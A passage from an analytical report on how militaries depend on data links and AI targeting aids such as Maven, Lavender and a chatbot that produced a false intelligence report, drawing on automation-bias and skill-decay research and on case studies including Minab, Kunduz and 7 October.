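Live video lets a commander follow individual soldiers during an attack, and some Russian headquarters appear to have done this extensively before they lost Starlink. After the cut-off, the pro-war commentator Alexander Sladkov lamented that "support for the actions of every assault trooper" had disappeared, according to The Insider. CEPA's *Sound of Silence* reports that some assault groups no longer knew where they were going.

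If so, those soldiers had been relying on somebody at a screen to find their way, and neither they nor their leaders could find it themselves when the screen went dark. They may have lost the skill through disuse or, like many American battle captains of the 1990s, never had it. Post's view that such assaults hardly need Starlink counts against this explanation. These comments also come from people watching a crisis. A proper test would compare groups that headquarters steered by video with groups that had only a plan and a radio.

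Steering from above has advantages, such as letting a drone pilot warn men approaching a wall that an enemy soldier is behind it. But it also leaves squad leaders little practice in making their own decisions.

According to Andreasen, Ukrainian commanders have the authority to strike targets in the areas they hold, while higher headquarters watch and can redirect effort. The regimental commander in the bunker enjoyed the view because, as he told Méheut and Konovalova, "You can see who is where and doing what." A commander inclined to micromanage would like it for much the same reason. Delta supports both delegation and micromanagement, so the army's rules and culture have to determine which prevails, as the Israeli critics of Tzayad also thought.

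### False and outdated reports on a shared map

In 2022 Delta took reports from soldiers, officials and "even vetted bystanders", according to The Japan Times (2022). Wide access helped Ukraine find Russian columns near Kyiv, but each added contributor could be mistaken or have their account stolen by an enemy. Users now log in with a hardware key or a second device, their names stay attached to their reports, and administrators can withdraw access. These measures make false reports easier to trace, but they help less when a crew films a decoy and reports it in good faith. Andreasen lists decoys, stale tracks, duplicate reports and compromised accounts among the failures that any army adopting such a system should train for.

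A marker's history can add false confidence. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of a Russian howitzer, which listed the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks and the units that had made them. Such a record keeps the next unit from wasting drones on a wreck. But if the howitzer is a plywood decoy, four attacks by three units can look like four confirmations, even though each crew may simply have believed the first report. The video software helps a little by putting an orange frame around anything it cannot clearly identify as friend or foe.

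The clearest account of commanders misled by a map comes from the Russian side. Ukrainian intelligence sources told Sedlák that after the cut-off, Russian commanders in the south had to rely on maps that exaggerated Russian gains. The sources have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Drone video can show that a subordinate doesn't hold a village he has claimed, and without it his superiors have only his report and a map based on it.

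### When dependence is a good bargain

Depending on a link can be sensible even when losing it would hurt badly. Let *G* be what a unit gains from each minute of connection, compared with its next-best way of communicating, and *L* what it loses in each minute of an outage because it had come to rely on the link. Dependence pays when

*G* × minutes connected > *L* × minutes disconnected

The two worldwide Starlink outages lasted about 184 minutes in total. If there were no others in a year, a unit relying on Starlink would be connected for more than 99.9 per cent of that year. Its dependence would do more good than harm unless a minute of outage did over 2,850 times as much harm as a minute of connection did good. On those figures, Ukraine was right to use Starlink heavily.

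The calculation understates the harm from outages because it treats them as random accidents. The loss at Kherson reportedly followed a decision by the supplier in the middle of an offensive, and the October limits reportedly followed a decision by an ally's government. An outage that comes because an operation is succeeding does far more harm per minute than one on a quiet night. A second link from a different supplier reduces *L*, which is why Brovdi called for more varied communications after the July outage.

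These calculations don't apply to the markers on the map, because a connection that works all year transmits a decoy's coordinates as reliably as a real gun's. Even if a drone team is right to depend on Starlink, it can still be wrong to attack a two-hour-old marker without checking the target again.

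## AI decision aids in targeting and intelligence

In Ukraine's Delta, software flags a probable vehicle in drone video, and a person identifies it before it goes on the map. Newer American and Israeli systems can also suggest targets, rank them and write up the intelligence behind them. An officer who receives a finished list or report has less work than one who starts from raw sightings, but sees less of the evidence.

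Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that earlier technology mostly changed the information people used to make decisions, whereas AI makes the judgment itself. This overstates the difference, since Patriot's computer was already classifying and ranking threats in 2003. But Patriot classified objects in the sky by how they flew, while the newer systems deal with buildings, people and cargoes, and much of the evidence about those is in documents and old photographs.

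Summers also points out that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A strike on a commander in a crowded district might be lawful and still lose the attacker an ally, a risk that ranking targets by military value would not show.

Intelligence staffs use similar tools to read and write. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes Marines on three ships in the Pacific who used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats.

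### The Maven Smart System, from data to approval

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes on Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that planners using Maven can do in minutes what used to take hours or days. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for Maven. Maven can then suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the fuel and munitions each would require.

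Accounts differ on how much the software contributes to choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In both accounts, the person who approves a strike starts from a site that the software helped identify.

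| Step | What happens | What an approver would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Maven draws on imagery, sensor data and reports | How old each item is |
| Summarising | Claude condenses documents | Whether the originals support the summary |
| Suggesting | Maven proposes possible targets | Why this site is listed, and what the system left out |
| Planning the attack | Maven helps to compare weapons and aircraft | Who else is within reach of the blast |
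| Reviewing | Lawyers and human reviewers examine the target | Whether the site is still military, using a recent image |

The time available to check a target depends on what kind of target it is. A fixed base is usually on a list that CENTCOM has built over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. According to Albergotti, people look at such a target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. With a moving vehicle, they may have only minutes.

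For a large opening attack, the average time per target is

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each one works) ÷ targets

If 20 people split 1,000 targets and each work 12 hours, they have about 14 minutes per target. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the real number of reviewers. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven, the programme behind the system, which puts its later capacity at 5,000 targets a day. The same 20 people would then have less than three minutes per target, which is enough to read a summary but not to look for evidence against it.

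### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). A UN mission later counted 157 deaths.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, so anyone relying on an image from before the wall would have been using information at least nine years out of date.

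American investigators preliminarily found in March that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to press reports summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Later reporting describes two chances to catch the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not pass it on, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

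Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

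If that is right, Minab is a poor example of automation bias. The software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is closer to disuse. A warning can also lose its value through repetition. If most of the files on Iran were old, the warning would have appeared on so many that it no longer distinguished the dangerous ones.

Commanders still had time to check. The building was a fixed target, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 14 people could cover in one 12-hour shift. Approving the target without that check was overreliance by the standard in the first section, though more on an old target file than on AI.

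AI's role is still in dispute. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who built the target lists were to blame. They said the base had probably been on CENTCOM's list for years, and that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can search far more information. But they were partly reasoning from normal practice. The military already had tools that might have found the school, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the computer-vision check in this case.

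Bloomberg, however, reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a program that works from an old list can repeat the list's errors in its recommendations. In that case, the software may have given an existing error higher priority and made it look recently checked. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that planners had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and that it was unclear whether the school was one of them.

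David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. But the dispute is about what that person saw and how long they had to look at it.

Some explanations do not involve software. In 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They may be defending their own work, but the planners at Minab did lack a map of civilian sites.

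The investigating officer submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM held on to it. An American official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings. The report was still unpublished in late October.

Palantir has since introduced upgrades meant to make Maven review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026). *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that CENTCOM also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

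This helps only if the software checks independent evidence. Comparing last week's satellite image with the one in the file could have revealed the wall, but rereading the same database would not provide an independent check. In either case, a commander who is allowed to dismiss the result could still proceed.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report falsely claimed that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The account comes entirely from four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN for *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and no document has confirmed the story.

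According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to assess intelligence drawn from a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. CNN did not identify the chatbot. It also did not say what the ship was carrying, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

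*Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a CNN story about a US military plan to board a ship. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked harder at the intelligence report and found that an analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the ship's cargo wrong. What prompted the closer look is not public. A boarding that might start a fight with China would normally get extra scrutiny, so a similar error about a less important ship could well have gone through.

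The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst can recognize a chatbot's answer on the screen, but once it is in the standard format, a reader in another headquarters has no reason to treat it differently from a report that three people spent a day on. Delta's markers at least show who reported a sighting and often include a picture of it.

False reports of something so rare can easily outnumber true ones, as with Patriot's missile tracks. If one ship in 100,000 carries nuclear weapons parts, and a chatbot always spots them but also wrongly reports them on one ordinary ship in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false reports for every true one. The report on this ship was more likely to be true if the analyst had some other reason to suspect the ship, but nobody has said that the analyst did.

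Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. It fits the definition, though outsiders don't know how the analyst checked the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

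### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used two AI systems to help choose targets in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures. Lavender marked people as suspected members of Hamas and another armed group, according to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine.

The magazine reported that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices in the first weeks of the war, although the system was known to be wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, which is long enough to confirm that the target is a man but not to find out whether he belongs to Hamas. At that rate he could approve 1,000 names in under six hours, and about 100 of them would be mistakes.

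In 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts of the review process conflict less than they seem to, because the denial describes the rules and the magazine's sources described what they did under pressure. An army can require an independent check even if its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. The sources were anonymous and had chosen to speak to a critical outlet, and outsiders cannot inspect the files. Records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would do much to settle the matter.

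### Options that never reach the commander

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, thinks that automation bias is the wrong name for much of this problem. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a pattern in which software determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any. Under automation bias, an officer sees three possible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it, whereas in the triage trap the officer sees one target and can only approve or refuse it.

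The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training officers to be sceptical helps them question a recommendation they are shown, but it cannot help them choose a building that the software left off the list. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show rival explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

Talbert describes an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was watching a hotel's cameras for a particular person, who left by a side door with his head down and a simple disguise. The software ranked the video from that door's camera low and promoted other matches. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested that he had left the building. The analyst then rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk.

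Filtering what commanders see is less new than Talbert suggests. AEGIS could already hide tracks it classified as clutter, and a human staff that brings a general three plans has rejected others, though the general seldom asks which. But the general can ask staff officers why they rejected a plan, and different officers might have kept a different one. A single program used by every headquarters discards the same things everywhere.

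The Iran cases only partly fit Talbert's argument that the option of checking disappears. At Minab, the warning was reportedly on the system, so it was still possible to check. Lavender fits better if the reports are right. Talbert classes the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias because, in his account, the crews could see evidence against the computer's classification. But the crew that hit the Tornado had so little outside information that it is doubtful they could see such evidence.

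A log of approvals does not record the options that software left out, but a headquarters could still look for them. Suppose software examines 1,000 sites and lists 50. Analysts could check 100 of the other 950 at random. If they found no real targets among them, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the software had missed no more than 28 targets, or 3 per cent of the 950 sites. The same method would show how often the software discards evidence that a site is civilian.

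### The Air Force's planning experiments

Software can also give commanders more options. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments that compared planning software with human staffs. In one, according to a general on the project, the software produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all ten plans were workable. The Air Force later reported that in another of the experiments, 97 per cent of the best program's options were workable, compared with 48 per cent of those from human teams, who took about 19 minutes.

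These differences are large, though comparing the best program with people in general overstates the software's advantage. The time saved also depends on who checks the plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each one, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than the staff in the first experiment needed to write three. With 97 per cent of plans workable, the officer would find a bad one only about once in 33 and would be tempted to stop checking.

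Offering ten plans addresses the triage trap only if the plans differ in substance. If all ten are routes for the same air strike, the option of not striking is still missing. Talbert nevertheless regards the Air Force's tests of AI targeting tools as a model, because the tools speed up the work while directing people's attention to the right evidence.

### Staff, time and error rates

The military case for Maven is that it lets a few people do the work of many. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven had matched the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the pace of the opening phase in Iran was more than double that of the 2003 invasion. Speed can also protect people, for instance when a missile launcher is about to fire.

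The number of wrong strikes, however, depends on both pace and accuracy:

wrong strikes = strikes × share that hit the wrong target

A force that doubles its strikes must halve its error rate to keep the number of mistakes the same. At 13,000 strikes, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 wrong targets. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the error rate for its Iran campaign, or a comparable rate for any earlier campaign.

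Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in snow, while soldiers did so 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are too old to describe the present system. They also cover only object recognition, and software could have correctly recognised the school at Minab as a building without identifying it as a school.

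*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, finds that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. The increase is only weak evidence that the software was to blame, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But the findings do count against assuming that the tools make strikes safer by themselves.

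Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models invented answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark predates the current models and tested recall from memory. Reading a manifest supplied by an analyst is an easier task, so the figures are weak evidence of how a chatbot would perform in the ship example.

Kane and Chaudhry's criticism of testing is stronger. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. In May it increased the number of approved suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the people and facilities that evaluate models. They also warn that operators will learn to distrust a model if nobody has worked out when it fails. Operators can therefore end up ignoring an untested aid as well as relying on it too much.

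It is also unclear how often people accept wrong recommendations. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research that puts the rate at 60 to 80 per cent, whereas the West Point cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. The rates differ so much that they must depend heavily on the task and how responses were scored, and neither comes from officers approving real targets.

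Even an accurate target list may not help win a war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as their programmers intended and that people might be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

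The military already has a procedure that could supply some of the missing error rates. Analysts assess the damage from a strike in three stages, and in the third they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Doing this for a random sample of strikes, including those that seemed to go well, would show how often the target differed from its description in the file. Cohen's sources said the third stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

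## What staffs can do when the feed is wrong or gone

A headquarters can lose an accurate picture because the feed stops, goes stale while the map still looks normal, or carries false information. When Starlink failed in July 2025, Ukrainian crews soon knew because their connection dropped. A staff gets no such warning when its map stops updating or shows a friendly aircraft as hostile, so it has to find the error before it can respond.

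| Condition | What the screen shows | What gives it away | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost feed | A blank display or an error message | The display itself | None; the staff can change to radio and paper at once |
| Stale feed | A normal map with old positions | Old time stamps, or icons that have all stopped moving | Ask a moving unit where it is |
| False feed | A normal map with a wrong position or identity | A report from elsewhere that disagrees | Compare the symbol with an independent source |

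A lost feed can leave a stale map on the screen if the software keeps showing the last positions it received. A completely frozen map is fairly easy to catch because it shows every moving unit in the wrong place. Staffs can expose it with one radio call, as long as they call a company that is on the march rather than parked.

A single false track is much harder to find. If one of 50 tracks is false, an officer who checks five at random has a one in ten chance of picking it. The staff would do better to check whichever track it is about to act on.

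### Rebuilding the picture by voice

Once a staff knows the feed has gone, it has to collect positions by radio. If 30 units report to one headquarters on one radio net and each report takes a minute, the first report is 29 minutes old when the last unit finishes. By then, a unit moving at 20 km/h could be almost 10 km from its mark on the map.

Battalions can save time by sharing the work of collecting positions. If five battalions each collect six positions at the same time, then take turns sending the headquarters a two-minute summary, the round takes 16 minutes instead of 30. The staff can also start with the units that are moving or near a boundary, since a parked unit's last known position is still good.

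A staff that copies its screen onto a paper map every hour saves time because it has a picture no more than an hour old when an outage begins. The copying also keeps its soldiers in practice at plotting, but someone has to attend to it on every shift, including those when nothing fails.

The Marine battalion described in Marine Corps Gazette used no staff computers. Its command post was three light vehicles parked in a U, with map boards hanging from their sides and no tents, generators or desks. The post survived the whole exercise, unlike its sister battalion's. The writer credits a small, agile and redundant headquarters, but this is a participant's impression and mostly concerns how hard the post was to find. The account does not measure the accuracy of the maps or how long orders took.

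### What happens when automation breaks down

The main evidence on how well people work manually after automation fails is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call its finding the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People with more automation performed better and had less workload while it worked. When it failed, they performed worse than people with less automation and had poorer situation awareness.

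Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions of the tool in each experiment by how much they automated and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse.

The average score was 0.51 for routine work, −0.34 for work after a complete breakdown, and −0.29 for situation awareness. These scores describe how consistent the pattern was. They do not show how much slower people were after a failure, which a commander would need to know. Only nine of the 18 experiments tested people after a breakdown.

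Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In air defence, for example, a system can plot radar contacts, label one "hostile", recommend firing or launch automatically. The meta-analysis found the most harm where a tool went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Across the six experiments that compared tools that stopped at analysis with tools that chose actions, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. One plausible reason is that people who choose their own actions have to keep thinking about the situation.

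The evidence for that figure is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin research group.

One of the two studies also puts the line in a different place. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, a student had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for a minute during the repair. One group of 14 always worked unaided. The other three groups used an aid for three 40-minute blocks and then worked without it. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault, the next also listed the steps to take, and the most automated one also carried out those steps once the student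 agreed.

Without their aids, the students diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Those who had used the two simpler aids had also become much better at keeping the oxygen level steady, while those whose aid had done this for them had become slightly worse. Performance therefore declined only in the group whose aid carried out the actions, not in the group that received a list of recommended actions.

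Endsley and Kaber reached a similar result with 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the execution of a task helped most in normal conditions, but people who no longer carried it out themselves recovered less well when the system failed. If this applies to headquarters, software that recommends a plan may do less harm to a staff's skills than software that also writes and sends the orders. However, staff work is very different from keeping an oxygen level steady, and nobody seems to have tested this idea on a staff.

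### Failures that give no warning

People in these breakdown tests knew they had lost their aid. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied unannounced failures. In their simulation, 204 students directed air traffic with software that missed six of 30 pairs of aircraft heading for a conflict. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft converging at the same height, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, it automatically moved one of the aircraft to a new height.

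Both groups resolved about the same share of the conflicts that the software missed, but students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 3 km in that time. But students with the less automated version raised more false alarms.

Students were also more likely to miss a conflict when they felt busier or more tired than usual, so command post staff on a night shift may be less likely to notice when the software misses something. But an earlier experiment by the same group found different warning signs, so a headquarters should not yet rely on any one of them to predict who will miss a failure.

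Manzey and colleagues also had the aid give a wrong diagnosis, its first, near the end of the last block in which students used it. They had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it, yet 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aid's degree of automation made no clear difference.

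Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. The 11 had probably looked at the numbers without taking them in.

This is a problem for any procedure that tells an officer to confirm a symbol on a second source. The officer can do the check, log it, and still miss the error. Having the officer write down what the second source shows before looking at the symbol might help, though the experiment did not test that.

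People seem to learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being warned that it can. In earlier studies by the same group, people who had never seen the aid fail in practice were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without a full check. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. Exercise controllers could therefore plant an occasional false track and see who notices.

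### Whether the pattern holds for professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis offers little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 experiments used people other than students, and those four show little of the pattern. But their own table shows that only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. It found no effect, but a single null result is too little to establish that professionals are immune.

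*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose as the software did more of the work, and their performance during failures did not get worse.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the aid in this experiment never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The equivalent in a headquarters would be an enemy attack while the map is still accurate, and one would expect a good map to help. Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment had few crews and that it tested situation awareness by asking which readings mattered, not what they currently were. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left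 them more out of touch.

The reply is convincing about that experiment but does not supply the missing evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

There is better evidence from professionals on wrong advice. In a 2001 simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. Pilots with an aid did better than unaided pilots when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. This supports the meta-analysis's distinction between analysing information and choosing actions, although the study tested the effect of wrong output rather than the loss of output.

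### Tests with military operators

Very few experiments have removed or corrupted a battle staff's display and measured the effect. The US Army's brigade trials mostly tested what staffs could do with a network. A commander would want to know how long a practised staff takes to rebuild its picture, how accurate the new picture is, and how many useful orders the staff issues in the meantime. No published study appears to report all three.

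The closest test of a false feed is *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001), an Air Force captain's thesis. Its participants were 56 operators of AWACS radar aircraft, whose job is to watch an air picture. Each worked alone at a simulator, directing unmanned aircraft to identify and shoot down intruders. Five minutes in, a message warned all of them of an attempted attack on the computer network. About ten seconds later, two new tracks appeared. For some operators, one was a friendly aircraft shown as hostile, and the other was a hostile aircraft shown as friendly.

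Twenty operators destroyed the friendly aircraft. Three suspected the track, asked a simulated AWACS crew about it and learned its true identity.

The result is striking, but the test discouraged operators from checking the system. During training, Fields had told them that it identified aircraft with 100 per cent accuracy. Their orders allowed them to fire at a hostile track without checking further, and they lost points for asking. They could not talk to each other during a simulated communications blackout. Several said afterwards that they had been too busy to ask or had forgotten that they could. Overreliance, by the standard in the first section, was partly built into the rules, as it was for the Patriot crews of 2003.

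Fields ran a second experiment with fewer tasks, using Air Force officers from various careers. He told them that an enemy might manipulate the messages they received, and had them rate their confidence in each track before firing. Those who received false tracks were, on average, about as confident as those who did not. False information did not make people measurably more cautious overall in either experiment.

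In the 2009 trial of networked reconnaissance platoons, soldiers usually caught false reports by checking with each other by voice, which the AWACS operators could not do. The soldiers also knew one another, and some of them could see the ground the reports described. The two trials were very different, but the comparison suggests that a staff should keep a voice channel separate from the system that carries its map.

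Some kinds of false information can hurt a team's performance even when its members talk to each other. Finomore, Sitz and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Cyber Disruption in a Distributed Team Decision Making Task*, had eight teams of three piece together clues about an imaginary terrorist attack. Teams performed worse when they received false statements that directly contradicted true ones. Statements that only hinted at something else had no detectable effect, although eight teams are too few to rule out a small one.

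A submarine experiment offers indirect evidence of how losing its network would affect a crew. Huf, Arulampalam and Manning ran a simulated surveillance patrol in Australia in 2003, with and without tracks from other vessels. The network made the picture more complete and helped operators hold contacts continuously, but it increased their workload. A submarine that lost the link would presumably have a less complete picture and less work. The patrol did not test the more important question of whether a crew used to the link would then do worse than one that had never had it.

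### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Israel watched its border with Gaza through cameras and other sensors, and soldiers in command posts could remotely fire machine guns mounted on towers along the fence. At about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, began a heavy rocket barrage and sent fighters through the fence. Its drones attacked cameras, communications equipment and the remotely controlled guns. Fighters then attacked the bases behind the fence, including Nahal Oz, where soldiers watched part of the border on screens, and Re'im, the headquarters of the Gaza Division.

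The army published the main findings of its inquiries in February 2025. It concluded that Hamas had in effect defeated the division for several hours, and that senior commanders took hours to understand this. Helicopter and drone crews struggled to tell attackers from soldiers and civilians on the ground.

A soldier whose camera failed could see at once that it had failed, but she could not see what was happening in front of it or whether cameras along the rest of the fence had failed too. Working that out meant combining reports from many posts, and the headquarters that normally did so was itself under attack. A loss that is obvious to soldiers at their posts can therefore leave commanders with an incomplete picture, and they may not know how much is missing.

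The loss of the sensors explains only part of the disaster. Israeli intelligence had misjudged what Hamas intended, and few troops were near the border on a holiday morning. Even with a perfect picture, the army would have been short of soldiers in the first hours, but it would have known sooner where to send the ones it had.

### The Kunduz hospital, October 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the military's findings that November.

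The aircraft had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites that would have shown the hospital. During the flight its data systems failed, so the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages. They then moved to a more distant orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and the greater distance made their targeting equipment less accurate. When they entered the coordinates they had been given, the sensors pointed at an open field.

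The crew fell back on a spoken description of the target from Afghan troops, relayed by an American on the ground who could not see the building. The crew picked the nearest large building that seemed to match, which was the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the equipment pointed to the right building, but the crew kept to the description.

The failed data links removed several chances to catch the mistake, since people elsewhere could have recognised the hospital on video. But the radio still worked, and about a minute before firing the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters staff had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match. The hospital's staff got a call through 12 minutes after the firing began, and headquarters staff took another 17 minutes to understand the error, by which time the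 aircraft had stopped firing.

A crew can also make mistakes when it stops depending on its screens. At Kunduz, the error came from the older method of matching a building to a description, and the coordinates would have corrected it. Waiting would also have carried little risk, because the crew had seen no hostile activity at the building. A printed list of protected sites would have worked without a data link, but it had to be on the aircraft before the link failed.

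### Lost skill and skill that nobody taught

An outage cannot show whether an officer has forgotten how to run a map board or never learned, because either officer simply fails.

Suppose a school tests two lieutenants on plotting 20 radio reports at the end of a course and again a year later. The first gets 18 right, then nine, and so has lost half the skill. The second gets nine right both times, so the low score a year later doesn't reflect lost skill. Short, regular practice without the screen should help the first lieutenant. The second needs proper teaching, because refresher sessions would mostly rehearse the same mistakes.

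The students in Manzey's study who had the most automated aid were only slightly worse at the end than at the beginning. They fell behind the others mainly because the others were still doing the work and kept improving. A young officer who joins a well-automated headquarters may likewise start with a basic skill and never get the practice needed to become good at it.

Like the identification experiments, these lasted only hours, so they cannot show how much a staff forgets over a deployment.

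In the field cases, lack of preparation explains more of the failures than skill decay does. The Israeli army accepted that it had not prepared for a surprise attack on the scale of 7 October, so its staffs had little chance to learn to fight one without their sensors and headquarters. The *Gettysburg*'s team, which could not help its captain regain an accurate picture, had seldom worked with the rest of the strike group. At Kunduz, the aircrew had neither a briefing nor the no-strike list.

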